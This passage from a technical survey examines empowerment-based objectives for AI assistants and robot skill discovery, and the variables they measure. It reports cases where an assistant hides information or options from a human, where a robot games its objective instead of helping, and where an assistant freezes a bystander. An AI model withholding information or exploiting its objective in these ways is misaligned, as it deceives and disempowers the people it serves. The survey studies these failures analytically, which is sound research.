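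The maximum is the same whether or not the person knows what her actions will do, but effective empowerment, which uses her actual behaviour instead, can be higher when she doesn't know. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that someone who pursues a given goal by a deterministic rule generates no directed information, because their actions vary only in response to the state. Suppose the woman always wants the door open. Without labels she presses at random, and the information between button and door, given X, is 1 bit. With labels she always presses the right button, and the information falls to zero. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment could then have a reason to leave the labels off. If she wanted the door open half the time and locked half the time, the information would be 1 bit with or without labels.

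Measures based on attaining goals change when labels are added, provided the assistant's model of her behaviour includes her ignorance. The simplest version that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow is the logarithm of the summed probabilities of attaining each goal. This gives log₂(0.5 + 0.5) = 0 bits without labels and log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit with them.

A label is useful only if the woman's actions respond to it. Abel and colleagues call an agent's capacity to respond to what it observes *plasticity*, and define it as the directed information from the agent's observations to its actions. They show that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. They also prove that an agent's plasticity and empowerment can't both be at their maximum over the same stretch of time. In their example, a mouse lives in a corridor of rooms,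 each with a lamp and a lever. At one end, the lamp follows a coin toss whatever the mouse does, so the mouse can learn from it but not control it. At the other end, the lever controls the lamp completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from the lamp.

The same trade-off applies to a display that can show only one bit. If it repeats whichever button the woman pressed, she fully controls what it shows but learns nothing about the wiring. If it shows X, she learns the wiring but cannot control the display. An assistant that maximised her empowerment over the display would have it repeat her button press. The limit holds only within one stretch of time, so a display could show X first and respond to her afterwards.

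### When an assistant gains by hiding something

An assistant that pursues the woman's reward has a reason to print the labels. If an open door gives her a reward of 1 and a locked one gives 0, the labels raise her expected reward from 0.5 to 1. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked when such an assistant would still limit what the human observes.

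In one model, a human and an assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows which outcomes it favors, and each observes the world separately. The assistant *interferes* if it takes an action when another would have had the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward but given the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second by merging or scrambling the first, but could not produce the first from the second in this way.

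If the assistant observes nothing that the human doesn't, it never needs to interfere. In one example, the assistant installs software on a remote machine, which succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment worth +1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the human does better to skip it and get zero. With a log, the human can choose to run it only when the installation has succeeded, for an expected value of +0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on.

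An assistant with private information may do better by hiding something from the human. Suppose it knows which of ten versions of a program are compatible with the machine, while the human sees only a list of the available versions. The assistant can't send a message, but it can remove entries from the list. Its best strategy is to remove the incompatible versions, so the human installs one that works. Each removal counts as interference, yet a human who knows the assistant's policy learns from the shortened list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that if one judges interference by whole policies instead of single actions, there is always a best solution without interference. The same holds for single actions if the assistant can send unlimited messages without penalty. They add that real messages take time and that people may misunderstand them.

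The assistant may also interfere to find out what the human wants. In another example, the human chooses between two computers that both lack graphics processors, and the assistant disguises one as a graphics machine to see which type the human prefers. The disguise is useful only if the human simply picks the option that looks better. It would be unnecessary if the human could state the preference or used the choice as a prearranged code.

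The remaining reason is human error. Emmons and colleagues model a person who picks the better of two options more reliably when the difference between them is larger. One setting of a command is worth nothing, and the other is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual tells the person which setting is better and by how much. A summary tells them only which is better, so they expect that setting to be worth 4. With the error formula's parameter at its middle value, the average reward is about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because the person makes more mistakes when only 1 is at stake. The calculation ignores the manual's length and depends on the assumption that people make more mistakes over small stakes, so it is weak evidence that shorter documents help real readers.

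In all of these results the assistant's objective is the human's reward, not empowerment, so the theorems don't show when an assistant that maximises empowerment would interfere. The definition of interference still applies. An interfering action and its more informative alternative change the world in the same way, so they receive the same empowerment score if the assistant observes the whole state and uses it as both outcome and conditioning variable. Such an assistant gains nothing by withholding information from the human, but it would do so for any other benefit, however small.

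Conditioning on the human's knowledge removes that indifference, because telling a person less can't increase their contextual empowerment over a fixed outcome. But empowerment can still disagree with reward. Suppose all ten versions of the program are available and five work. Removing the five that don't raises the chance that an uninformed human installs a working version from 50% to 100%, but lowers their empowerment over which version ends up on the machine from 3.32 bits to 2.32.

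Emmons and colleagues' simulation contains a more extreme case. A simulated human chooses one of five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers. The human sees the first number for each product, and the assistant sees the second for some of them. The assistant can also hide products, which the human then never picks. Over 30,000 trials per setting, when the assistant had no private information, hiding products only lowered the reward. The more private information it had, the more hiding products helped. When the assistant had private information about two products and the human chose almost at random, the reward was highest with four of the five products hidden. This left the human with only one product to pick, and so zero bits of empowerment over the purchase.

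## Experiments that change the measured variable in a single agent

When an assistant helps someone, the result depends on that person's behavior as well as on the outcome variable. Experiments with a single robot or program avoid this complication. Researchers can keep the agent's body and surroundings the same, change the variable in its objective, and compare what it does.

### Letting the sensor evolve

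In their 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues let an evolutionary algorithm choose the outcome variable. Their simulated agent lives on an endless grid with a signal source at the centre, and the signal weakens with distance. The agent can stay put or step to one of the four neighbouring cells. Its sensor has up to 20 sampling points at fixed positions around the agent, and the reading is the point with the strongest signal. The algorithm added and removed sampling points at random, and in each generation it kept the five layouts with the highest four-step empowerment after subtracting a small penalty for each point.

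The agent can reach 41 cells in four steps, so a sensor that reported its exact position would give log₂ 41, or about 5.36 bits. A sensor with 20 possible readings can give at most log₂ 20, about 4.32 bits, so in every layout some cells had to share a reading. The best cells to merge in this way depended on where the agent started. Within 11 cells of the source, the best layouts were compact blobs whose readings roughly gave the agent's displacement from the source. From 12 cells outwards, the best layouts were thin arcs that gave only the direction of the source. Arcs also appeared in the populations closer to the source, but they had lower empowerment there.

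Klyubin and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which the sensor stayed fixed and the agent's set of possible jumps evolved. Many different sets of jumps did equally well. They suggest this is because an agent can choose its actions freely, whereas a sensor can extract only the information available in the environment. They expect that the choice of actions would also be narrowed in real bodies, where acting uses energy.

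The same paper shows how much the score depends on resolution. A Sony AIBO robot dog lay on a desk and tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds while an infrared sensor measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment from one recording of 1,000 actions, sorting the angles and distances into different numbers of bins, and got results from 0.52 to 2.03 bits. A book stood in front of the robot for part of the time, and conditioning on whether it was there raised the range to 0.61–2.15 bits. A two-state context automaton built only from the robot's own data often recovered most of this gain.

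In a third experiment, a program balanced a pole on a moving cart by always pushing in the direction that led to higher empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues stress that nobody gave the program this task. But the outcome variable was the angle of the pole after ten pushes, and the cart's position had no effect on the score. Choosing the angle therefore partly took the place of stating a goal.

### Skills that differ in posture or in position

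A robot with many joints has too many action sequences to list. Skill-discovery methods replace them with a smaller set of behaviours, called skills, each with its own label. The robot learns the skills through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a method of this kind called DIAYN. It picks a label Z at random and has the robot act on that label for a whole episode. A second program, the discriminator, predicts the label from each state S that the robot visits. The aim is to increase the information that the states carry about the label:

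$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$$

In each state *s*, the robot's reward is log *q*(*z* | *s*) − log *p*(*z*), where *p* is the probability of picking label *z* and *q* is the probability that the discriminator assigns to it given the state. With eight equally likely skills, the reward is zero if the discriminator gives the correct label a probability of 1/8, which is chance level, and 3 bits if it gives it a probability of 1. Another reward term encourages random actions within each skill, which pushes the skills further apart.

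Eysenbach and colleagues interpret this as maximising the empowerment of an agent whose actions are the skills. Unlike a channel capacity calculation, the method keeps the labels equally likely and changes the behaviour each one produces. The discriminator receives states but not actions, because an outside observer can't tell how hard a robot arm is gripping a cup that doesn't move. A robot with a force sensor could tell, so the difference would count under the 2005 measure.

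Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method on the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose state contains 111 numbers. When the discriminator received the full state, the Ant learned to jump and to walk in curves, but not to walk in a straight line. They then gave the discriminator only the Ant's centre of mass, so that skills had to differ in where they took the robot. To compare the two, they trained a controller that chose a new skill every 100 steps and earned one point for each of five waypoints it reached in order around a square with four-metre sides. The controller did better with the skills trained on centre of mass, but they report this result only as learning curves.

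This test favors the position-only version because the waypoint reward also depends only on the centre of mass. The restriction gave the robot advance information about which feature the later task would use, so Eysenbach and colleagues describe it as a form of supervision. If the task had been to raise one leg, the same restriction could have made the skills less useful.

Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, changed the objective as well as the variable. Their method, DADS, uses the next state S′ as the outcome variable and the present state as the conditioning variable:

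$$I(S';Z \mid S) = H(S' \mid S) - H(S' \mid S,Z)$$

The robot benefits when the changes it produces vary overall but are predictable within each skill. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) distinguishes several of these methods by their outcome variables: the final state in the earlier method Variational Intrinsic Control, all visited states in DIAYN, and transitions between states in DADS.

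Sharma and colleagues ran DADS on the Ant with either the full state or only the Ant's horizontal position. They measured how much the Ant's path varied when it repeated a skill, relative to how far it moved. Restricting the variable to position reduced this variation. But DADS with the full state still produced more consistent paths than DIAYN with position only, so the form of the objective mattered too. They restricted both methods to position in all later Ant tests, so those tests didn't measure how much the restriction contributed to the navigation scores.

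A comparison on a robot arm more clearly separates the effect of the objective from the effect of the measured variable. Park and colleagues' method uses a learned distance that gives more weight to changes that are hard to bring about. They trained it and three older methods on the full state, and separately on only the three coordinates of an object on the table. On the full state, DIAYN, DADS and LSD all neglected the object. LSD, which rewards ordinary distance, had succeeded with this arm in earlier published work, but that success relied on using only the object's coordinates. Park and colleagues' method did about as well on the full state as the best older method did on the object's coordinates, and it improved further when it also used only those coordinates. A better objective therefore reduced the need to choose the variable by hand but did not remove it.

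Park and colleagues tried rescaling LSD's state by dividing each variable by its typical spread, but the arm still failed to learn to move the object. They then trained 16 skills with each method on the full state of a simulated kitchen with 13 tasks, such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle. The skills from their method completed 10 tasks on average, compared with 4 for DIAYN, 2 for LSD and none for DADS.

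### Measuring distance in time

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) measures the distance between two states by the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other, because this number does not depend on how a designer records the state. It is the same whether a program stores positions in metres, in centimetres or as a camera image.

Their method learns a function φ that places each state in a space with only a few dimensions. States one step apart in the world can be at most one unit apart in this space. Each skill *z* is a direction, and the robot tries to move as far as possible along it:

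$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big)^\top z\right] \quad \text{with} \quad \|\phi(s)-\phi(s')\| \le 1 \text{ for adjacent states}$$

Because φ has so few dimensions, it scores best when they represent changes that take many time steps. A walking robot can bend a leg in a few time steps but needs many to cross the floor, so position tends to dominate even if nobody specified it. METRA doesn't estimate empowerment, because its result is a distance, not a number of bits.

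Park, Rybkin and Levine compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments, without restricting the observations by hand. In three of them, the robot received only camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. METRA was the only method that found varied ways for a four-legged robot and a humanoid to move around from images. LSD had learned to move around when it received joint angles and positions, but it failed with images, where the difference between two sets of pixels is a poor measure of how far a robot has travelled.

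The designers still made some choices themselves. In the image-based walking tests, they coloured the floor so the robot could work out its location from the picture. They also scored the walking robots largely by how much ground the robots covered, which suits a method that favours long journeys.

Time is also an imperfect measure of how important a change is. When getting from one state to another takes longer than getting back, the shorter trip limits how far apart METRA can place them. For example, if a vase can be knocked off a table in one step but can't be repaired, METRA still has to place the intact vase and the broken one close together. Park, Rybkin and Levine acknowledge this limitation in general terms and suggest using an asymmetric distance to fix it.

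### Bringing human judgment back in

More recent methods often specify which differences should count. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains skills to control specific state variables while limiting side effects on the others. Its closest predecessor, DUSDi (2024), increases the mutual information between a skill and its target variables and reduces it between the skill and everything else. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) uses several discriminators, each with its own part of the observation and its own reward, so success in one part can't substitute for success in another.

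Other methods take guidance from examples or people. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) trains an encoder on reference motions before the robot looks for skills, so the choice of motions influences which differences the encoder detects. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) still maximises information between skills and states but adds human feedback. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) describes a similar turn to prior knowledge among methods that maximise distance. Researchers began this work to avoid task rewards, and many now accept some human input about what the skills should be for.

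### Deciding when two texts describe the same state

Language models that browse websites or operate software usually receive the state as text. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) wanted to measure such agents' capabilities without writing a test for every goal. They define effective empowerment over the environment's underlying state, not over the agent's observations as in the 2005 measure. But their estimator receives only text, so it has to treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as the same outcome.

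The estimator, EELMA, uses a pretrained text encoder to turn each text into a short list of numbers. It then trains a network to pick out the text that came later in the same run from among texts taken from other runs. The network does this from the current text, both with and without the agent's action. EELMA estimates empowerment as the average gain from knowing the action. In two games with known states, a small grid with boxes and a four-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with direct calculations.

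To test the representation, Song and colleagues had a small language model reword the game descriptions in many ways. Direct counting then breaks down, because a sentence that occurs only once has only one recorded action after it, which leaves no variation to measure. The average estimates, in bits, were as follows:

| Method | Grid | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, original descriptions | 0.134 | 0.295 |
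| EELMA, original descriptions | 0.149 | 0.223 |
| Counting, reworded descriptions | 0.011 | 0.082 |
| EELMA, reworded descriptions | 0.155 | 0.025 |

EELMA handled the rewording well on the grid but badly on the Tower of Hanoi. Song and colleagues nevertheless call the method robust, citing a root-mean-square error of 0.127 bits on the reworded Tower of Hanoi. That figure is hard to reconcile with the averages, which differ by 0.27 bits, because a root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the average error over the same states with the same weights. In their appendix, they acknowledge a substantial loss of accuracy on this puzzle.

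The choice of encoder also affected the result. On the reworded grid, the error was 0.054 bits with one encoder, 0.045 with a larger version of it, and 0.034 with a third, smaller than both. Using the first encoder without adapting it to the game roughly doubled its error to 0.107 bits. These errors are large relative to the true average of 0.134 bits.

Even after different wordings of the same state are merged, an empowerment estimate can still count states that don't matter for the task. Song and colleagues applied EELMA to four language models on four kinds of simulated website. Estimated empowerment followed task reward closely on three of them, but the rank correlation across all 16 combinations of model and site was only 0.39. On the imitation Reddit site, Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment for outside pages in 43 of 106 runs. It did poorly on the tasks, but its estimated empowerment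 was similar to that of two more successful models because it reached so many different pages.

A customer-service test produced a similar error. On airline tasks, EELMA's estimates rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits. On retail tasks, where all three models failed almost every time, the estimates fell with model size. The smaller models made up various invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message, and EELMA counted this as influence even though it was of no use to anyone.

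The same method also detected a difference that affected what the agent could do. When an agent had to find and enter login details, correct entries scored 0.268 bits on average and incorrect ones −0.094. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure partly reflects estimation error, but the gap fits the wider access that a successful login gives.

### From a robot's skills to a person's options

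The problem with the robot arm could plausibly arise in assistance too. An agent can satisfy an objective that covers the full state by varying whatever is easiest to vary, so an assistant might add settings to a fan while a more important device stayed out of reach. Restricting the variable to position or to the object worked for the arm because the experimenters knew the later task. This remedy is harder to apply to an assistant designed to avoid inferring goals, which doesn't know the task in advance.

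A robot and its discriminator train together, so the robot can learn to encode information in any differences that the discriminator can detect, including slight ones in posture. But a person doesn't relearn how to move so that an assistant's software can tell their actions apart. The amount of information that a trained robot can send through a variable may therefore greatly overstate the control that a person would have over that variable.

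These skill-discovery experiments also provide little evidence about what the person knows, and none of them includes a case like the woman at the unlabelled door. Eysenbach and colleagues restricted what the discriminator saw, and Sharma and colleagues restricted what their prediction model saw, but neither restriction tested a robot that lacked information when choosing its actions.

A poor choice of variable mostly wastes training time for a single agent, because a controller with 16 skills can ignore the useless ones. The same mistake in an assistant can reduce the person's options, because the assistant acts on the world that the person has to use. The robot that put its crate in front of the radio, for example, took away the options of the person that it had failed to measure.

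## Assistants tested with simulated humans

Researchers often test empowerment-based assistants on a *simulated human*, a program that plays the person's part and may be a game character, a path planner or a network that imitates recorded play. The experimenters know the program's goal and can hide it from the assistant, so they can measure how much the assistant helps when it doesn't know what the human wants. How much of the world the simulated human sees affects what researchers can learn from the test about the choice of outcome variable.

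### Giving the human separate sensors

In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, described a computer-controlled companion for a dungeon game. The player walks through rooms and corridors and shoots enemies, and the companion should protect and follow the player without a script. On each turn, it chooses the action with the highest expected value of

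$$0.5\,\mathfrak{E}^{P} + 0.2\,\mathfrak{E}^{C} + 0.3\,\mathfrak{E}^{T}$$

The first term is the player's empowerment and the second is the companion's own. The third, *transfer empowerment*, is the capacity from the companion's actions to the player's sensor. It keeps the companion close enough to be useful. Without it, the companion would not follow the player into a narrow corridor, where it has few options.

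In this calculation, the player has its own sensor, which registers the player's position, rotation and health, and whether the game is running, lost or won. It registers other characters only within two squares. When an enemy was about to shoot the player, the companion killed the enemy as long as the player's empowerment had any positive weight. With a weight of zero, the companion would have no reason to act, because its own sensor registers nothing about the player's condition.

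At first, however, the companion ignored wounds that would not kill the player within its two-turn lookahead, even though the player's sensor included health. A wounded player moves and shoots as well as a healthy one, so a wound removes no options. Guckelsberger and colleagues solved this by changing the model of the player so that a character with 3 of its 10 health points left carries out its chosen action only 30% of the time and otherwise does nothing. Every wound then reduces empowerment. Adding a variable to the outcome therefore gives an assistant a reason to protect only the person's influence over that variable, not the variable's value.

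The sensor also belongs to the character in the dungeon, so it might miss enemies on the far side of the room that a person at the keyboard would see. Guckelsberger and colleagues judged the companion by watching its behaviour in a few scenarios, and left how people would experience it to later work.

Salge and Polani also gave the human separate sensors in their simulations. In one, a laser blocks a person's way but does not harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, which lets the person walk past. The person's sensor registers only their own position, so the score measures only mobility. With visual sensors, the score might also reflect which views the person could reach. Salge and Polani describe the choice of human sensors as a less obvious parameter of the method, and they expect it to make a large difference to which abilities a robot protects.

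Salge and Polani also compute a version with the robot's sensors as the outcome variable, which they call human-to-robot transfer empowerment. It measures how much the person can influence what the robot senses, and a robot that maximises it stays within the person's reach. Human empowerment and transfer empowerment would be identical if both parties sensed everything, so Salge and Polani restrict the sensors in their simulations to make the scores differ. They would generally value one bit of human empowerment more than one bit of transfer empowerment.

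A robot can raise the transfer score by responding consistently to the person. In one simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it has a clear line of sight, which makes its position depend on what the person does. Any other consistent response would score just as well. Salge and Polani suggest that people could learn such responses and use their movements as simple commands.

Neither version accounts for what the person knows beforehand. Salge and Polani condition on the "objective" state of the world for simplicity, although they note that an agent's own experience could be used instead. If that state includes the wiring of the unlabelled door, the woman still has 1 bit of control by their measure. Modelling her senses corrects the outcome variable, but the measure is still conditioned on information she doesn't have.

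### Counting the states a person can reach

Empowerment is hard to estimate for somebody else, because the assistant needs to know which actions that person could take and what each would do. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, therefore proposed three simpler measures of the "choice" open to another agent, the leader. *Discrete choice* is the number of states the leader can reach in *n* steps. *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the state after *n* steps, given the present state and the helper's actions:

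$$EC_n = H(S_{t+n} \mid A^{\text{helper}},\, s_t)$$

Conditioning on the helper's actions stops the helper from raising the score by moving randomly. *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action. It equals one-step entropic choice if each action leads with certainty to a different state.

Entropic choice equals effective empowerment plus H(S | A), the uncertainty about S that remains once A is known, so the two measures agree in a deterministic world. In a world with randomness, entropic choice also counts chance events. A lamp that flickers at random adds 1 bit of entropic choice and no empowerment, so a helper could raise entropic choice by making the world more random.

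Immediate choice ignores the results of actions. Like effective empowerment, it falls to zero once the buttons are labelled and the woman at the door always presses the right one, so a helper that maximised it would have a reason to keep her unsure which button to press.

Franzmeyer and colleagues first tested discrete and entropic choice in small grids where the leader wanted to reach an apple. In one grid, the helper had to stand on a switch to hold a door open. It did so when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later rewards. In a second grid, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end passage, and the helper only had to stay out of the way. A helper that looked only a short way ahead and gave strong weight to later rewards stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because a dead end offers few options. A helper that looked further ahead did not block the entrance.

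In the blocked-passage case, the outcome variable did not match the relevant variable. The helper counted every reachable cell equally, but the leader cared about only one. Franzmeyer and colleagues could detect the mistake because they judged the helper by whether the leader got the apple, which was not part of the helper's score. They also ran AvE on both grids with horizons from 1 to 12, and it succeeded on both only with a horizon of 2.

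The larger tests used immediate choice. In a foraging game, two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A leader trained with a cooperative partner had 55.3% of the maximum immediate choice and 94.3% of the maximum reward when its partner cooperated, but 19.1% and 4.0% when its partner moved at random. A helper that maximised the leader's immediate choice eventually did about as well as one trained on the leader's own reward.

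In a game of tag, three helpers protected a leader from three pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often when the helpers were trained to increase the leader's immediate choice than when they shared the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues attribute this to more frequent feedback, because immediate choice gives a helper a signal at every step, while a helper trained on the leader's reward learns mainly from captures.

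In both games, the helpers received the entropy directly from the leader's own network. An assistant has no such access to a person, so it would have to estimate the person's next action from past behaviour. The published scores do not include the errors this would add.

Another test had no map or movement. A helper received one unit each of three resources per turn and shared them between two consumers, each of which used only two of the three kinds. When the helper allocated resources at random, 33.6% of the consumers' attempts to consume failed. The failure rate fell to between 7.1% and 8.2% with helpers that maximised the consumers' choice, and to 8.1% with a helper trained on the consumers' rewards. Because the choice measures depend on how the agents being helped actually behave, they can reflect preferences shown in that behaviour, even though the helper never models a goal explicitly.

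### Learning the influence of a human's actions

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* introduces a method named Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), which keeps the human's actions in the calculation and scales to larger worlds. Its objective adds up effective empowerment over time:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, I(A^{H}_{t};\,S^{+} \mid S_t)\right]$$

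Here A^H is the human's present action, S is the joint state of human and robot, and S⁺ is the joint state at a random later time. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later terms less weight. It also sets how far ahead S⁺ is, on average 1/(1 − γ) steps, or ten if γ is 0.9.

Like EELMA, ESR trains networks to pick out which state came later in the same run, a technique known as *contrastive learning*. One network receives the present state, the robot's action and the human's action, and a second does without the human's action. After training, each network's score for a later state is close to the logarithm of how much likelier that state is in this situation than in general, up to a constant. Subtracting the second score from the first leaves

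$$\log \frac{P(s^{+} \mid s, a^{R}, a^{H})}{P(s^{+} \mid s, a^{R})}$$

plus a constant that does not affect which behaviour is best. If the human's action doubles the probability of the later state, the logarithm is 1 bit. The robot receives the difference between the scores as its reward and learns by trial and error to make it large. It does not need a simulator or a list of goals, but it has to observe the human's actions, which may be hard outside a simulation.

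Leaving the robot's action out of both networks slowed learning, especially in grids with many boxes. A robot that took the most empowering action at each step, without planning ahead, did far worse than the standard version with γ at 0.9.

The first main test used a grid in which a simulated human walks to a goal while the assistant moves boxes out of the way. With two boxes, ESR and AvE eventually earned the human similar rewards, although ESR learned more slowly. With more boxes, up to ten, ESR did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

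The second test used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The simulated human was a network trained to imitate recorded play, and the assistant received the state in the form of an image. The average rewards were as follows:

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
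| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR did best in all three kitchens. It beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%, which is the more informative comparison because the random assistant beat reward inference in two kitchens and AvE in all three. The results show that an assistant can help while measuring influence over the whole joint state. But a small kitchen contains few things that a cook could change but wouldn't care about, so the results provide little evidence about how well this would work in a house full of irrelevant settings.

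The joint state also includes the robot's own body, so the robot can raise its score without helping. Suppose a person steps left or right and then returns to the same spot, so that their position no longer shows which way they went. If the robot moves to the same side and stays there, the later state still depends on the person's choice, and the score is up to 1 bit higher. ESR conditions on the robot's present action, but this does not exclude the robot's later responses. In one Overcooked kitchen, the ESR assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. This might be good teamwork, or it might partly be a way to amplify whatever the human did, and the total reward does not show which.

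*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* acknowledges a related limitation, warning that a robot able to restrict its own observations might exploit the objective instead of helping.

### What the theorem about reward assumes

The theorem linking ESR's objective to reward holds for a sufficiently large γ. With *J* for the person's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, it reads

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

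The number β measures how reliably the person picks better actions over worse ones, and *e* is about 2.718. If β is 10, the person's reward is at least 0.27 when effective empowerment is 1 and at least 0.54 when it is 4. The inequality only sets a minimum, so an assistant could raise effective empowerment from 1 to 4 while the person's reward fell from 0.9 to 0.6.

The person in the theorem chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value, which depends on the true state and the robot's actual behaviour. This person makes mistakes, but never because something is hidden from them. At the unlabelled door, they would be more likely to press the button that opens it, even if nobody had told them which button that was.

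The theorem's assumption of uniformly spread rewards becomes unrealistic when states include many irrelevant details. Suppose each state records whether a room is warm and ten on/off details that nobody cares about, giving 2¹¹, or 2,048, states. If the person's rewards are drawn from the uniform distribution, the share that falls on warm states averages 50%, with a standard deviation of only 1.1 percentage points. Under this assumption, someone who cares mainly about warmth would be extraordinarily rare. According to the proof's appendix, other distributions would need a correction term favouring the states that people are likelier to want. To calculate that term, an assistant would need some of the knowledge about people's goals that ESR was designed to do without.

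The last assumption is that the person can reach every state given unlimited time. In the proof, this assumption supports the claim that the same long-run pattern emerges wherever the person starts. That claim would fail if some changes were permanent, such as a vase breaking.

In this limit, once the person's reward is fixed, the distant state no longer depends on the present action. The action still carries information about that state because it reveals which reward the person is pursuing, and hence where they will spend their time. The measure therefore comes to reflect what a person's actions reveal about their goals more than what any single action causes. The experiments used a γ of 0.9, and the paper does not show that this is large enough for the theorem to apply.

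Another difference is that the theorem conditions on the whole history of states and human actions, while the algorithm conditions only on the present state. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* notes that this difference disappears if the state stores the history. But then the outcome would also contain a log of the person's actions, which brings back the problem of the sensor that records everything.

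### People the assistant does not serve

An assistant that measures one person's options can reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* examines this in five-by-five grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk towards their own goals, and boxes obstruct them. The assistant learns to raise the user's empowerment, and the experimenters then compare the bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant acts at random.

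The formal definition uses the person's next three actions, the full state after them and everyone's actual behaviour. The much simpler algorithm in the appendix tries each possible first action, lets all the agents move at random otherwise, and records only the person's position after three steps. The score therefore ignores where the user and bystander are trying to go.

Four versions of the assistant had different powers, and each faced 100 random layouts. A second assistant inferred the user's goal instead of maximising empowerment. The bystander lost empowerment in the following shares of the layouts:

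| What the assistant can do | Maximising empowerment | Inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows are within the range of chance, but those in the last two are not. The study attributes the 96% to an assistant pursuing a goal treating the bystander as interference and freezing it. The assistant that maximises empowerment already expects the bystander to move at random, so it has less to gain from freezing it. If this is right, the low 27% is partly due to a simplification in the estimator, and a more realistic model of the bystander might change it.

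Measuring empowerment by position can also understate what a bystander loses. In some layouts, the assistant pushed a box towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. On an open floor, blocking one of five reachable cells lowers one-step empowerment from 2.32 bits to 2, a drop of only about a seventh, even when the blocked cell is the bystander's only goal.

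The study also tested an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, using 110 layouts where an agent had to fetch a key before it could score. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but it reduced the user's reward. If the study used the same algorithm here, neither person's measured empowerment directly included having the key, because the key is not part of a person's position.

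### The variables side by side

The next table compares the variables in these methods. The horizon for AvE comes from Franzmeyer and colleagues, who ran the original code.

| Method | Human's action | Outcome variable | Conditioning variable | Horizon | Estimator | Separate model of human perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion in the dungeon game | Sequence of moves and shots | Player's sensor: position, rotation, health, game status, nearby characters | Present state | 2 turns | Capacity, from simulated turns | Yes, for the character |
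| Salge and Polani's human empowerment | Sequence of movements | Human's own position | True state of the world | 3 steps | Capacity, from a model of the world | Yes, for the outcome only |
| AvE | Random actions in simulated runs | Final state | Present state of the simulator | 10 steps | Variance of final states | No |
| Discrete and entropic choice | Implicit in the leader's behaviour | Later state | Present state and helper's actions | 1, 3 or 12 steps in the grids | Observed frequencies of transitions | No |
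| Immediate choice | Next action | None; the action stands in for the next state | Leader's present situation | 1 step | Entropy of the leader's network | No, but the leader in tag cannot see the helpers |
| ESR | Present action | Joint state at a random later time | Present joint state and robot's action | About 10 steps on average if γ is 0.9 | Contrastive networks | No |
| Bystander study | First of three actions | Person's own position | Present state of the grid | 3 steps | Simulated runs with random moves | No; people see goals that the assistant does not, but the score ignores this |

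Only the two methods with separate human sensors were published with demonstrations alone, without measurements of how much reward a simulated human earned. The methods with measured rewards mostly take the outcome from the simulator's state. None of the seven rows has a conditioning variable built from what a person has seen and remembers.

### Why a shared state hides a perception mismatch

Because ESR's human and robot share all their observations, the perceived variable Z is the same as the assistant's state S, and for any pattern of human behaviour

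$$I(A;Z) = I(A;S)$$

Suppose researchers built one assistant to maximise the human's influence over what the human perceives and another to maximise the human's influence over the assistant's state. In this test, both would compute the same scores, take the same actions and earn the human the same reward, so the results could not show which design is better. More runs or a larger kitchen would not help, because the simulation does not separate what the human perceives from the assistant's state.

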